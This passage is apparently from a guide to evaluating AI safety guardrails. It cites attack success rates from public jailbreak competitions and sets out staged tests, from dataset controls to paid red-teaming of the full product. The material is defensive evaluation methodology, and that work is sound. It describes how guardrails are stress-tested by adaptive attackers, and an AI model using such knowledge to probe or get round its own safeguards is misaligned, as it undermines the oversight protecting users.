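A fixed test cannot measure how well a guardrail resists attackers who use each response to choose their next prompt. Competitions come closer. Gray Swan has run 19 public ones since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. In its November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. FAR.AI also searches for new attacks for its leaderboard, but not yet for ones that adapt.

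A team with one public and one synthetic result can claim only that the guardrail had a certain recall and false-positive rate on those prompts at the threshold tested. The further tests below start with those that need the fewest resources, and those that need users or skilled attackers come later.

1. **Run the four controls on both datasets.** If they find nothing, the team can claim that length, an obvious difference in source and near-copies within its data do not explain the scores. A team that trains its own guardrail can add a leave-one-dataset-out test here, which supports a claim about the training method on unseen public sources.
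2. **Fix the threshold and test hard benign prompts that somebody else wrote.** If the guardrail flags none of 300 independent prompts, the team can claim a false-positive rate below about 1% for prompts of that kind. This comes early because it needs no harmful material and can rule out a guardrail quickly.
3. **Have outsiders write private prompts under the product's own policy.** Some should be pairs that differ only in harm. If the guardrail catches 170 of 200 independent unsafe prompts, the team can claim a recall of 79% to 89% on the kinds of request the writers covered.
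4. **Reword a sample of those prompts and translate it into the languages that users write in.** If the error rates barely change, the team can claim that the result does not depend on particular phrases, and can extend it to the languages tested.
5. **Run the guardrail on live traffic without blocking, then audit flagged and unflagged prompts.** This supports a claim about false alarms and precision for that product in that period. It supports a claim about recall only as precise as the number of misses the reviewers found.
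6. **Repeat the audit on a schedule and add newly reported attacks as a separate test set.** The team can then claim that error rates have stayed within a stated range since launch, and can say how long it took to fix each new threat.
7. **Pay skilled people to attack the complete product.** If they fail, the team can claim that a group of that size and skill, with that much time and access, did not find a way through.

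A product with few users and little potential for harm may reasonably launch after the fourth step and continue with the fifth. If a single miss could cause serious injury, the paid attacks should come before launch, because an audit can find such a miss only after a user has sent the prompt.
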